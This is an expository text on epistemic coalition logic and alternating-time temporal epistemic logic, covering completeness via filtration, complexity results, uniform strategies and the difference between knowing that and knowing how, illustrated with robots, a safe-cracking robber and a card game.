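C_A φ requires ‖φ‖ to contain one particular set, the set of reachable states. If ‖φ‖ and ‖ψ‖ both contain it, so does their intersection, and C_A φ ∧ C_A ψ therefore implies C_A(φ ∧ ψ). For [A] there may be several smallest sets, and ‖φ‖ has to contain only one of them. This is why robot 1 at q0 can exclude either position 1 or position 2, but not both at once. A modal operator is *normal* only if, among other things, it combines over conjunction as C_A does. Because [A] is not normal, Ågotnes and Alechina could not use the general theorems about products of normal logics.

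The model contains the links and the effectivity function side by side, and no condition connects them.

### What the language can express

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge introduced ATEL partly to express conditions such as "a group can bring about φ if and only if ψ is common knowledge in it". Ågotnes and Alechina list several more that need only one round:

- K_a φ → [a]K_b φ: agent a can communicate its knowledge of φ to b.
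- C_A φ → [A]ψ: common knowledge of φ in A suffices for A to ensure ψ.
- [A]ψ → D_A φ: A can ensure ψ only if its members have distributed knowledge of φ.
- D_A φ → [A]E_A φ: the members of A can turn their distributed knowledge of φ into something each of them knows.

None of these is valid for all φ and ψ. Each is true throughout some models but not others, so an engineer could use them as requirements on a system. The last one fails in the carriage model. At q0 the robots' pooled information identifies position 0, but E_{1,2} pos0 is false at every state, so by liveness no coalition can bring it about.

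The second formula excludes states where A has the common knowledge but lacks the power. It does not imply that the power depends on the knowledge, so "suffices" means less here than in ordinary speech. For example, the robots can bring the carriage to position 0 from any position, so C_{1,2} φ → [1,2]pos0 is true at every state of the carriage model whatever φ is.

### Ability without common knowledge of ability

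Suppose that two people stand before a heavy, shut door, which opens only if both push. Person 1 either unbolted it earlier or left it bolted. If person 1 did unbolt it, person 2 may have seen this, but person 1 does not know whether person 2 did. The possibilities are:

- s0: the door is unbolted, and person 2 saw it happen.
- s1: the door is unbolted, and person 2 did not see it happen.
- s2: the door is still bolted.
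- o: the door is open.

Person 1 cannot tell s0 from s1, and person 2 cannot tell s1 from s2. State o has links only to itself:

s0 —1— s1 —2— s2  o

At s0 and s1, the state changes to o if both push and otherwise stays the same. At s2 and o, the state stays the same whatever they do. Let *open* be true only at o. Then [1,2]open is true at s0, s1 and o, and false at s2.

At s0 both people know that they can open the door. But person 1 considers s1 possible, where person 2 would not know that they can. State s2, where they cannot open the door, is reachable from s0, so C_{1,2}[1,2]open is false at s0, and [A]φ → C_A[A]φ is not valid. Adding this formula as an axiom produces a stronger logic. The converse, C_A[A]φ → [A]φ, is valid because whatever is common knowledge is true.

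Requiring more levels of knowledge does not help, since the bolted door can lie at the end of a longer row of states.

Common knowledge of φ → ψ does not allow one to pass from [A]φ to [A]ψ, because common knowledge concerns the states that the agents cannot exclude now, while ability concerns the next state, which may not be among them. In the door example, the door is shut at all three states reachable from s0, so it is common knowledge at s0 that the door is not open, which is equivalent to *open* → ⊥. The two agents can still open it, so [1,2]*open* is true at s0, but [1,2]⊥ is false by liveness.

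If φ → ψ is a theorem, then [A]φ implies [A]ψ, because theorems are also true at the next state. This *monotonicity rule* lets us combine laws about coalitions with laws about knowledge. Suppose that A can make φ common knowledge in a group G, and that a disjoint coalition B can make ψ common knowledge in G. By superadditivity, A ∪ B can bring about C_G φ ∧ C_G ψ. That formula provably implies C_G(φ ∧ ψ), so by the monotonicity rule A ∪ B can make φ ∧ ψ common knowledge in G. The proof uses no law that connects coalition power and knowledge.

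The language can express that agent a knows that it can ensure φ, written K_a[a]φ, but not that a knows how to ensure φ. Knowing how requires one action that works in all the states that a considers possible, and an effectivity function does not record which action forces a set.

### The canonical model and its two defects

Ågotnes and Alechina's proof system simply joins the two lists. It has the five axioms in the table above, a rule for replacing a formula inside [A] with a provably equivalent one, the usual axioms for K_a, and the fixed-point axiom and induction rule for C_A. The system is complete if every consistent formula, meaning one whose negation the system cannot prove, is true at some state of some model.

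The proof begins, as in ordinary epistemic logic, with the *canonical model*, whose states are all the maximal consistent sets of formulas. Agent a has a link between two states when they contain the same formulas of the form K_a ψ. A coalition A other than Agt can force a set of states X at a state s when, for some formula ψ, [A]ψ belongs to s and every state containing ψ is in X. The definition uses ψ because most sets of states do not correspond to any formula. Agt can force X at s when the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X at s.

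The aim is to prove a *truth lemma*, that a formula is true at a state exactly when it belongs to that state. The lemma holds for [A]ψ when A is not Agt. If [A]ψ belongs to s, then by definition A can force the set of states containing ψ. Conversely, suppose A can force that set. Then there is a formula γ such that [A]γ belongs to s and every state containing γ also contains ψ. So γ → ψ must be provable, since otherwise γ ∧ ¬ψ would be consistent and some state would contain it. By the monotonicity rule, [A]ψ then belongs to s. The case of Agt reduces to that of the empty coalition.

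The lemma fails for C_A because compactness fails, as it does without coalition operators. The set {E p, E^2 p, E^3 p, …, ¬C p} is again a counterexample. Replacing p with [1,2]open gives another, because a long enough row of states before the door makes any finite part of the set true.

The second defect is that the canonical model's effectivity function, which specifies each coalition's powers, may violate principality even though it satisfies the first five conditions. This can happen because the model has infinitely many states. A finite model fixes both defects.

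### A finite model for one formula

As in ordinary common-knowledge logic, the proof now keeps only the finitely many formulas relevant to a single consistent formula φ. This *closure* contains the subformulas of φ, the formula K_a C_A ψ for each member a of A whenever it contains C_A ψ, and the negations of all these. (Ågotnes and Alechina also add C_A[A]ψ for each [A]ψ with nonempty A, which only their stronger logic requires.)

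Let p stand for *open*, and take the formula that is true at s0 in the door model:

φ = [1,2]p ∧ ¬C_{1,2}[1,2]p

The closure consists of p, [1,2]p, C_{1,2}[1,2]p, K_1 C_{1,2}[1,2]p, K_2 C_{1,2}[1,2]p and φ, together with their negations. Each state of the finite model is the set of closure formulas in some canonical state, so canonical states that contain the same closure formulas are merged. This step is called *filtration*.

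Each finite state contains one formula from each of the six pairs. That would allow 64 combinations, but only six are consistent, because the three formulas about common knowledge are provably equivalent, each implies [1,2]p, and the other formulas determine whether φ holds. The six combinations differ in whether p is true and in whether the two people lack the ability expressed by [1,2]p, have it without common knowledge of it, or have it with common knowledge.

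Two finite states are linked for agent a when they contain the same K_a formulas. In the example, the two states with common knowledge are linked to each other for both agents, and so are the four states without it. A state without the ability is reachable from each of those four, so C_{1,2}[1,2]p is false in all four, as it should be.

To define the powers, one needs formulas that describe sets of finite states. The *description* of a finite state is the conjunction of its formulas. For a set X of finite states, let δ_X be the disjunction of the descriptions of its members. Then:

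- A coalition A other than Agt can force X at a finite state x when [A]δ_X belongs to *every* canonical state whose part is x.
- Agt can force X at x when [Agt]δ_X belongs to *at least one* such canonical state.

The difference between "every" and "at least one" matters because [A]δ_X is usually not in the closure, so of two canonical states with the same part, one may contain it and the other not. In *Epistemic Coalition Logic*, Ågotnes and Alechina (2012) took the powers at x from a single canonical state, so choosing another state could give different powers. The 2015 version removes this dependence on the choice of state.

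Using "at least one" for all coalitions would not work. One canonical state might contain [1]δ_X and another [2]¬δ_X. If both had part x, agent 1 could force X at x and agent 2 could force its complement, so by superadditivity the two together could force the empty set. Using "every" for all coalitions could violate maximality, because the empty coalition might fail to force the complement of X because of one canonical state, and Agt might fail to force X because of another.

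### The truth lemma for the finite model

The truth lemma for the finite model has to hold only for formulas in the closure. The proof is by induction on formula length, and the case of K_a is the same as in ordinary epistemic logic.

For [A]ψ, let X be the set of finite states that contain ψ. Then δ_X is provably equivalent to ψ, because every canonical state satisfies exactly one description and the descriptions of states outside X contradict ψ. So a canonical state contains [A]δ_X exactly when it contains [A]ψ. Since [A]ψ is in the closure, either all canonical states with the same part contain it or none do. Therefore [A]δ_X belongs to every such state exactly when it belongs to at least one.

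The case of C_A ψ has two directions. For the first, suppose that C_A ψ belongs to x and that some member a of A has a link from x to y. By the fixed-point axiom, K_a C_A ψ also belongs to x, and the closure has to contain this formula for the step to work. Linked states share their K_a formulas, so K_a C_A ψ belongs to y, and therefore so do C_A ψ and ψ. Repeating the argument along any chain of links shows that ψ belongs to every reachable state.

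The proof of the opposite direction uses the induction rule, as Halpern and Shore's proof does for ordinary common-knowledge logic. Let W again be the set of finite states from which every reachable state contains ψ. Once the system proves δ_W → ψ and δ_W → E_A δ_W, the rule yields δ_W → C_A ψ. The first of these premises is immediate.

To prove δ_W → E_A δ_W, take a state x in W, a state y outside W, and a member a of A. There is no a-link from x to y, since otherwise y would also be in W, so x and y differ on some formula K_a θ. If K_a θ belongs to x and its negation to y, then by positive introspection the description of x implies K_a K_a θ, and therefore that a knows the description of y is false. In the opposite case, negative introspection gives the same result. Since one of the descriptions must be true and a can exclude all those of states outside W, the description of x implies K_a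 δ_W. This holds for every x in W and every a in A, so δ_W → E_A δ_W is provable.

Coalition operators may occur in ψ and in the descriptions, but the argument uses no laws about them and treats a formula such as [1,2]p like an atomic proposition.

### Checking the powers again

Filtration produces a new effectivity function, which may not describe powers that coalitions could have. The truth lemma alone does not rule this out, because it covers only formulas in the closure, while the conditions on effectivity functions apply to all sets of states.

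Liveness, safety and monotonicity carry over because δ_X is ⊥ for the empty set, provable for the set of all states, and provably implies δ_Y when X is a subset of Y. For maximality, suppose the empty coalition cannot force Z, the complement of X, at x. Then some canonical state with part x does not contain [∅]δ_Z. Since δ_Z is provably equivalent to ¬δ_X, this state contains ¬[∅]¬δ_X and, by the maximality axiom, [Agt]δ_X. One such state is enough, so Agt can force X at x.

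Superadditivity has three cases. If disjoint coalitions A and B do not together make up Agt, [A]δ_X and [B]δ_Y belong to every canonical state with part x, and so does the combined formula for A ∪ B. If they do make up Agt and neither is empty, the same reasoning places the combined formula in every canonical state with part x, which is more than Agt requires. If one is Agt and the other is empty, some canonical state with part x contains [Agt]δ_X. That state also contains the empty coalition's formula, which belongs to every canonical state with part x, so the axiom applies there. The sixth condition then follows because the model is finite.

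Obendrauf, Baanen and colleagues verified soundness and completeness with Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof, in *Lean Formalization of Completeness Proof for Coalition Logic with Common Knowledge* (2024). They split the argument for maximality into nine steps. The only step that took much work was proving that the description of a complement is equivalent to ¬δ_X, which is obvious on paper but required inductions over lists of states. They also allowed common knowledge for the empty group. Since they count chains of one or more links and the empty group has no links, C_∅ φ is true everywhere, even when φ is a contradiction.

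The system is therefore complete, so the answer to the opening question is no. Every valid formula that mixes coalition power with common knowledge follows from the two separate lists of laws, without an axiom connecting C_A with [A]. The proof is harder than Pauly's because it has to go through a finite model to handle reachability.

### Distributed knowledge

The same holds when one adds D_A, with or without C_A, though the proof needs one more construction. The relation for D_A should be the intersection of the members' relations, but the axioms cannot guarantee this. Suppose that neither agent 1 nor agent 2 can tell x from y, but the model has a separate relation for D_{1,2} that does not link x and y. The axioms allow this, even though the agents should not be able to tell the two states apart by pooling what they know.

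The remedy is to replace x with two copies, x and x′, and y with two copies, y and y′. Agent 1 confuses x with y and x′ with y′, while agent 2 confuses x with y′ and x′ with y. Each agent still considers one copy of each original state possible, but no two different states are linked for both agents, so the intersection of the agents' relations now matches the relation for D_{1,2}.

Ågotnes and Alechina take the general version of this construction from epistemic logic and add coalition powers. A coalition other than Agt can force a set at a copy if the set contains all copies of some set that the coalition can force at the original. The new model may be infinite, so the sixth condition needs its own proof. It holds because the smallest set that the empty coalition can force at a copy consists of all copies of the smallest set it can force at the original.

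### The cost of deciding satisfiability

Adding coalition operators to epistemic logic does not raise the complexity of satisfiability either. The table lists the class for which each logic's satisfiability is complete, assuming at least two agents for logics with common knowledge.

| Knowledge operators | Without coalitions | With [A] | With all of ATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_a and D_A | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
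| K_a and C_A, with or without D_A | EXPTIME | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

The lower bounds in the middle column follow from those in the column to its left, since adding operators cannot make the problem easier. The PSPACE upper bound was harder to prove. If a state contains [A₁]ψ₁, …, [A_k]ψ_k for disjoint coalitions, then by superadditivity some possible next state has to satisfy all of ψ₁, …, ψ_k. A program that searches for a model has to check this for every maximal family of disjoint coalitions, and n formulas can produce 3^(n/3) such families. Ågotnes and Alechina avoid storing them all by numbering the families and examining them one at a time, reusing the same memory. The current number has only polynomially many digits, and the branches have length O(|φ|³).

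The EXPTIME upper bound relies on a stronger result about ATEL. Walther's *Strategic logics* (2007) shows that satisfiability for ATEL is EXPTIME-complete, building on a 2005 workshop paper in which he proved this for the language with both common and distributed knowledge. Since [A]φ is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ in ATEL, the bound also applies to epistemic coalition logic.

The knowledge operators in ATEL do not raise the complexity of satisfiability. Walther, Lutz and colleagues proved in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* that the problem is already EXPTIME-complete for ATL, which has no knowledge operators. Earlier work had established this only for a set of agents fixed in advance, and otherwise gave a doubly exponential upper bound. ATL has its own form of reachability, since ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ is true when φ holds at every state that play can reach. One formula can therefore constrain indefinitely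 many states even without C_A.

Walther's procedure starts from all candidate sets of formulas. In *Satisfiability of Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic through Tableaux*, Belardinelli (2014) gives a procedure for ATEL with individual knowledge that constructs such sets only as needed. Its worst case is the same, but he expects it to be faster on average.

Belardinelli also considers models that have a single initial state and contain only states that play can reach from it. In these models the two kinds of reachability are no longer independent. If ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ is true at the initial state, then φ is true at every state of the model, so no agent can consider a state possible where φ is false. His example is the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F¬K_a φ, which can be true in such a model but never at its initial state. For the same reason, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ implies ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G C_A φ at the initial state. This implication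 fails in unrestricted models, because a link can lead to a state that play never reaches. The two lists of laws are enough for epistemic coalition logic only because its models don't restrict how links and transitions are related.

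## Knowing that a group can win and knowing how

The laws about coalitions and common knowledge stay separate partly because the ability operator ignores what a coalition's members know. This does little harm in a single round, but over several rounds the operator attributes abilities to agents that they could never use. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem with a banker and a robber.

The banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. The robber then has to type a digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks the robber in the vault. The states are:

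- q0: the banker has not yet set the code.
- q1: the code is 0.
- q2: the code is 1.
- *open*: the safe is open, and stays open.
- *jail*: the robber is in the vault, and stays there.

The robber cannot tell q1 from q2 but recognises the other states. In ATEL the formula ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open, where r is the robber, is true at q0. The strategy that makes it true is to wait at q0, type 0 at q1 and type 1 at q2. Adding a knowledge operator does not help, because the robber knows the exact state at q0, so K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is also true there.

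### Uniform strategies

A strategy s_a for agent a is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in linked states, that is, if q ∼a q′ implies s_a(q) = s_a(q′). A coalition's strategy is uniform if each member's strategy is. This condition uses only each member's own links, so it does not assume that members exchange information during play. Models must give an agent the same available actions in linked states, since otherwise the agent could tell the states apart by its options.

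Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, proposed this restriction for ATEL. The idea comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, in which a player makes one choice for each set of positions that look the same to that player. Jamroga pointed out that the restriction could not be expressed in ATEL's original models, where an action was just the set of states it might lead to. Typing 0 leads to the open safe from q1 and to jail from q2, so in those models it would count as two unrelated choices. Expressing the restriction therefore requires naming actions independently of their outcomes.

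From here on, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ranges over uniform strategies that depend only on the current state, unless stated otherwise. The robber now has only two strategies, typing 0 at both q1 and q2 or typing 1 at both. The banker can defeat either one by choosing the other digit, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is false at q0. A better memory would not help the robber, because he cannot distinguish the history q0, q1 from the history q0, q2.

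For a single round, [A]φ is true at the same states whether or not strategies must be uniform. Only the action at the current state affects the next state, and any available action is part of some uniform strategy, which prescribes it at the linked states too. Requiring equal options at linked states excludes some models, but it makes no new one-round formula valid, because the missing actions can always be added as duplicates of available ones. The completeness result for epistemic coalition logic therefore still applies. The laws of larger coalitions and superadditivity also still hold for longer play, because uniformity constrains each member separately, so two disjoint coalitions can combine their uniform strategies into another uniform strategy.

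### Four levels of ability

Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four possible meanings of "agent a can ensure φ". The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowing how (de re) | One uniform strategy ensures φ from every state that a considers possible. |
| Knowing that one can (de dicto) | From every state that a considers possible, some uniform strategy ensures φ. |
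| Having an executable strategy | Some uniform strategy ensures φ from the actual state. |
| Possibly behaving the right way | Some function from states to actions ensures φ from the actual state, even if a could not follow it. |

Each level implies the ones below it, and none of the implications can be reversed.

The robber at q0 might happen to open the safe, but has no executable strategy for doing so. Robot 1 in the carriage model has the same problem at q0, because its ATEL strategy for avoiding position 1 prescribes different actions at q0 and q2. If robot 1 pushes at both, robot 2 can move the carriage to position 1 at once by waiting. If robot 1 waits at both, robot 2 can move the carriage there by pushing twice.

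Robot 1 can, however, keep the carriage away from position 2. Its strategy is to push at q0 and q2 and wait at q1. This strategy is uniform, and it keeps the carriage moving only between positions 0 and 1. Bulling and Jamroga use this example in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* to show that an agent can have an executable strategy without knowing it. At q0, robot 1 doesn't know that it has one because it considers it possible that the carriage is already at position 2, where the goal has already failed.

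At q1 the robber knows that he can open the safe. Typing 0 works at q1 and typing 1 works at q2, so K_r⟨⟨r⟩⟩X open is true. But neither digit works at both states, so he does not know how to open it. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's more realistic version, the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. The robber can execute the strategy "Type 23087 whatever happens", and he knows that some strategy of this kind will work, but he doesn't know which one.

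Bulling and Jamroga say that agents have *objective* ability if an executable strategy exists, and *subjective* ability if they can also identify the strategy. Objective ability is useful for describing agents such as a garbage-collecting robot that runs its manufacturer's program and need not know why the program works.

With uniform strategies, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ expresses objective ability and K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ expresses knowing that one can. In general, neither expresses knowing how, because K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ requires only that each state the agent considers possible has a successful strategy, which may differ from state to state.

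### A law of ATEL that fails

Even before one asks for knowledge of the strategy, uniformity invalidates a central law of ATEL:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ

A coalition can keep φ true for ever exactly when φ holds now and the coalition can reach a next state from which it can keep φ true for ever. Bulling and Jamroga explain that, under this law, a planner with a long-term goal can look for a good opening move and leave the rest of the plan until later.

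The proof for ATEL shows where the difficulty arises. From left to right, suppose a strategy keeps φ true forever. Then φ is true now, and the same strategy keeps it true from whatever state comes next. From right to left, let Z be the set of states from which A can keep φ true forever. At each state in Z, pick the first joint action of some successful strategy. That action leads only to states in Z. If φ holds now and A can force the next state into Z, A can do so and then use the action picked for each state it reaches. Play then stays in Z, so φ stays true.

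The first half of the proof also works for uniform strategies. The second half picks an action for each state independently, so the actions for two linked states may differ.

The two sides of the law differ at q0 for the robber when φ is ¬jail. He can stay out of jail forever by typing 0 at q1 or 1 at q2, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G¬jail is true at both states. The next state after q0 must be q1 or q2, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X⟨⟨r⟩⟩G¬jail is true at q0. He is also not in jail at q0, so the right-hand side is true there. The left-hand side is false because each of his two uniform strategies puts him in jail if the banker chooses the other digit.

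The corresponding law for eventual goals is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ. It also fails at q0 when φ is *open*. The robber cannot ensure at q0 that the safe opens, but he can after waiting one step. Jamroga had already noticed this in 2003, in a card game where a player has no winning strategy before the deal but has one after it, whatever the cards. He took this as a sign that uniformity alone was not the right repair.

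Common knowledge satisfies an equation of the same shape, and its largest solution is exactly the set of states that reachability picks out. For uniform strategies, the largest solution can include states where no such strategy exists. The equation Z = ¬jail ∧ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩X Z has {q0, q1, q2, open} as its largest solution, which is the set of states where ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G¬jail is true in ATEL. The robber has a uniform strategy only at q1, q2 and open, and this smaller set is not a solution, since q0 also satisfies the right-hand side when Z is {q1, q2, open}.

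This causes a problem for model checking, because the ATL method of deleting states computes the largest solution. For ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G¬jail, the method starts with the four states outside jail and deletes none of them, because from each one the robber can force the next state to be among the four. It therefore gives the wrong result that the formula holds at q0.

The failure can occur even without an opponent. Bulling and Jamroga describe an absent-minded husband who should kiss his wife exactly once in the morning. If he doesn't, she gets angry, and if he does it twice, she gets suspicious. He cannot tell whether he has already kissed her. Kissing her once takes him to a state from which he can stay out of trouble forever by never kissing her again. But a uniform strategy has him either always kiss her, which makes her suspicious, or never kiss her, which makes her angry.

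The same example refutes a second law of ATL, ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬φ → ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩Gφ. According to this law, if φ can stay true forever, then all the agents together can keep it true. The husband is the only agent in the model, and a morning without trouble is possible, but he has no strategy that produces one. Unlike the robber, he would have such a strategy if he could remember what he had done.

### One strategy for every reachable state

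To express knowing how, a logic needs a clause that first fixes the strategy and then tests it at every state the agents have to take into account. For groups, the logic must also specify which states those are. *Feasible ATEL* does this with several new ability operators, one of which uses the common-knowledge relation of the coalition itself. *Alternating-time Temporal Observational Logic* (ATOL) lets any group Γ supply the relation. The notation below is in the style of *Strategic Ability under Uncertainty*, where Jamroga and van der Hoek rewrote ATOL because they thought its original notation unfortunate.

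- M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(Γ) φ if and only if there is a uniform strategy s_A such that, for every state q′ reachable from q for Γ, φ holds on every sequence in out(q′, s_A).

Replacing C(Γ) with E(Γ) restricts the test to states one link away, and D(Γ) restricts it to states that no member of Γ can rule out. Γ need not be the coalition that acts. For instance, a consulting firm may work out a plan that a company's staff carry out. Each combination of relation and group needs its own ability operator. This is clumsy, and evaluating formulas at sets of states will make the separate operators unnecessary.

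With Γ = A, the new formula resembles C_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, and the difference is the order of the quantifiers:

- C_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ: for every reachable state, there is a uniform strategy that ensures φ from it.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(A) φ: there is a uniform strategy that ensures φ from every reachable state.

The second implies the first. The robber at q1 shows that the converse fails, even for a group of one.

If a group commonly knows how to enforce φ, it also commonly knows that it knows how, so the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(A) φ → C_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(A) φ is valid for the indexed operator. The corresponding formula for plain ability, [A]φ → C_A[A]φ, is not valid, since the bolted door is a countermodel. The indexed version holds because any state reachable from a reachable state is itself reachable. A strategy that enforces φ from every state reachable from q therefore also enforces φ from every state reachable from any of those states.

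The laws about G and F still fail if we require knowledge of the strategy, although the example with the robber is no longer a counterexample. At q1 he no longer counts as able to stay out of jail, because neither digit works at both q1 and q2, so both sides of the law are now false at q0. But there are other counterexamples to both directions.

Bulling and Jamroga's example is a tired man at a shooting gallery. A rubber duck is in either the left or the right cell, and both cells are closed. He can shoot left, shoot right or open the cells to look, but they close again a moment later and he forgets what he saw. While the cells are open, he knows a strategy that hits the duck, such as "always shoot left" if it is in the left cell. He can reach a state in which he knows how to hit the duck by looking, but he does not know how beforehand, because a uniform strategy without memory prescribes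 a single action whenever the cells are closed. If he always looks, he never hits the duck, and if he always shoots in one direction, he may miss.

The other direction of the law fails when the cells start open and the duck is visible on the left. The man knows that shooting left will hit it. In the next state the cells are closed, and by the links at that state he no longer knows where the duck is. This direction fails even if he remembers everything he sees, because the clause evaluates an ability operator inside another as if the agent had only just begun to observe.

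Since the equations no longer describe the ability operators, Bulling and Jamroga's *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus* adds explicit fixed-point operators to the one-round language. These operators can express a kind of ability that ATL cannot, that of agents who can always recompute their strategy as they carry it out.

A program that checks ATOL formulas has to consider whole strategies. It can guess one action for each set of indistinguishable states, delete the transitions that the guess rules out, and test the goal in the remaining model. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that model checking for both Feasible ATEL and ATOL is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. ATEL formulas can be checked in polynomial time without those answers.

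The extra difficulty comes from having to find one strategy that suits several states, not from common knowledge itself. Jamroga shows in *Knowledge and Strategic Ability for Model Checking* how to replace C_A with ability operators. He gives each agent an "epistemic double" that can move the system along that agent's links to marked copies of the original states. C_A φ then means that the doubles of A's members cannot reach a copy of a state where φ is false by any finite series of such moves. The translation works with or without uniform strategies, and the number of states and the length of the formula grow at most in proportion to the number of agents.

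### Acting without a chance to talk

Jamroga and Ågotnes replace the single robber with a gang. If the robbers can talk before they act, they can pool what they know and pick a strategy that works in every state that none of them can exclude. This is ability indexed by D. If they have to coordinate without talking, it seems that each must be able to identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can, know that the others know this, and so on.

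The induction rule for common knowledge makes the argument precise. Suppose the members are cautious, meaning that they play a joint strategy S only if each of them knows that S will succeed from the present state and that all of them are playing it. Let ψ be the statement that they all play S, and φ the statement that S succeeds from the present state. The supposition is then ψ → E_A(φ ∧ ψ), and the rule gives ψ → C_A φ. So cautious members play S only in states where it is common knowledge among them that S succeeds, and in those states ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(A) is true of their goal.

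C_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ would not be enough for them, because it allows a different strategy at each state. One member could then carry out its part of a strategy for one state while another carries out its part of a strategy for a different state. Even the stronger condition does not guarantee coordination, since several strategies may satisfy it and the members still have to settle on the same one. The weakest point of the argument is the assumption of caution, because people often act together when they are far from certain what the others will do.

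### The gambling robots

Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a card game in which one condition holds and the other fails. The deck has three cards: an ace (A), a king (K) and a queen (Q). Robots a and b get one card each, and each sees only its own. The ace beats the king and the queen, and the king beats the queen. The robots then act once, at the same time. Robot a either keeps its card or exchanges it for the one left in the deck. Robot b either does nothing or changes the ranking so that the queen beats the ace but the other rankings stay the same. The robots *win* if a ends up with the better card.

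A deal is written with a's card first, so at AQ robot a has the ace and b the queen.

| Deal | Left in the deck | What wins |
|---|---|---|
| AK | Q | a keeps, whatever b does |
| AQ | K | a keeps and b does nothing, or a exchanges, whatever b does |
| KQ | A | a keeps, whatever b does, or a exchanges and b does nothing |
| KA | Q | a exchanges and b changes the ranking |
| QA | K | a keeps and b changes the ranking |
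| QK | A | a exchanges, whatever b does |

At KA, for example, a's king loses to b's ace under either ranking. If b has changed the ranking, a wins by exchanging the king for the queen. At QA, a holds the queen and has to keep it, because the card in the deck is the king.

Robot a cannot distinguish deals that give it the same card, and neither can b. The six deals therefore form a ring:

AK —a— AQ —b— KQ —a— KA —b— QA —a— QK —b— AK

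Every deal is reachable from every other, and for every deal some pair of actions wins. So after any deal, a and b have common knowledge that they can win together, and C_{a,b}⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩X win is true at all six states.

A uniform strategy for the pair tells a what to do with each card it might hold, and b likewise. Let S be the following strategy:

- Robot a keeps an ace and exchanges a king or a queen.
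- Robot b changes the ranking if it holds an ace and otherwise does nothing.

S wins at AK, AQ, KQ, KA and QK. It loses at QA, where a exchanges its queen for the king and b's ace beats the king. A strategy that differs from S only in having a keep the queen wins at QA but loses at QK. No uniform strategy wins at both, because a has to keep the queen at QA and exchange it at QK, and a cannot tell the two deals apart. So one strategy can win at every deal in a set unless the set contains both QA and QK.

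Suppose the deal is AQ. The deals one link away are AK and KQ, and those two links away are QK and KA. S wins at AQ and at all four of these deals, so both robots know that S wins, and both know that both know it. The only deal three links away is QA, where S loses. With QA included, all six deals must be tested, and no strategy wins at every one. So ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩_E({a,b}) X win is true at AQ, but ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩_C({a,b}) X win is false there and, for the same reason, at the other five deals.

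How far a single strategy works depends on the deal. From AQ or KQ, one strategy can win at all deals within two links. From AK or KA, one strategy can win at all deals within one link but not within two. From QA or QK, no strategy can win at all deals even within one link, because these two deals are neighbours and no strategy wins at both.

The chain shows how doubt would spread between cautious robots that had S in mind. S loses at QA, so a won't play its part of S when it holds a queen, because the deal might be QA. When b holds a king, it considers QK possible, where a won't play its part, so b won't either. When a holds an ace, it considers AK possible, where b won't play its part, so a won't either. At AQ, therefore, a won't play its part of S, even though S wins there, both robots know that it wins, and both know that they both know.

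This seems too cautious. If the robots played S whatever cards they held, they would win after five of the six deals. The condition indexed by C(A) describes groups that insist on certainty at every level, but a group probably does not need that much certainty to coordinate well.

The pair could win after every deal if robot b could send one instruction to robot a before they act, because b can always find a joint strategy that wins at both of the deals it considers possible. If b holds a king, it considers AK and QK possible, and a wins at both by keeping an ace and exchanging a queen. If b holds an ace, b changes the ranking, and a wins by keeping a queen and exchanging a king. If b holds a queen, b does nothing and a can keep its card. Robot a could not give the instruction instead when it holds the queen, because it then considers QA and QK possible, and no joint strategy wins at both.

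## Testing one strategy at many states: constructive knowledge

ATOL's many ability operators do not cover every way a group might identify its strategy. For example, after the deal AQ in the card game, one strategy wins at every deal within two links. But ATOL can test a strategy only at the deals one link away, at all reachable deals, or at the deals the robots cannot rule out by pooling what they see.

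*Constructive Strategic Logic* (CSL), which Jamroga and Ågotnes proposed in 2007, needs only one ability operator. Its models are the same as before, and strategies are still uniform and depend only on the current state. But a formula is now true or false at a nonempty *set* of states Q, written M, Q ⊨ φ, and not only at a single state.

### Truth at a set of states

The main clauses are:

- M, Q ⊨ p if and only if p is true at every state in Q.
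- M, Q ⊨ ¬φ if and only if φ is not true at Q.
- M, Q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if there is a uniform strategy s_A such that, for every q in Q, φ holds on every sequence in out(q, s_A).
- M, Q ⊨ C_A φ if and only if M, {t} ⊨ φ for every state t reachable for A from some state in Q.
- M, Q ⊨ Ĉ_A φ if and only if M, R ⊨ φ, where R is the set of all states reachable for A from states in Q.

A conjunction is true at Q when both parts are. Truth at a single state q means truth at {q}, and once play is under way, formulas under X, G and F are evaluated at each later state separately. The clauses for Ê_A and D̂_A are like the one for Ĉ_A, except that R contains the states one link away for Ê_A and the states that no member can exclude for D̂_A. K̂_a applies to a group whose only member is a.

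C_A and Ĉ_A range over the same states, but C_A evaluates φ at each state separately, while Ĉ_A evaluates it once, on the whole set. For an atomic proposition the result is the same. Since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ requires a single strategy that works from every state in the set, Ĉ_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ has the same truth condition as ATOL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_C(A) φ and expresses that A commonly knows how to ensure φ.

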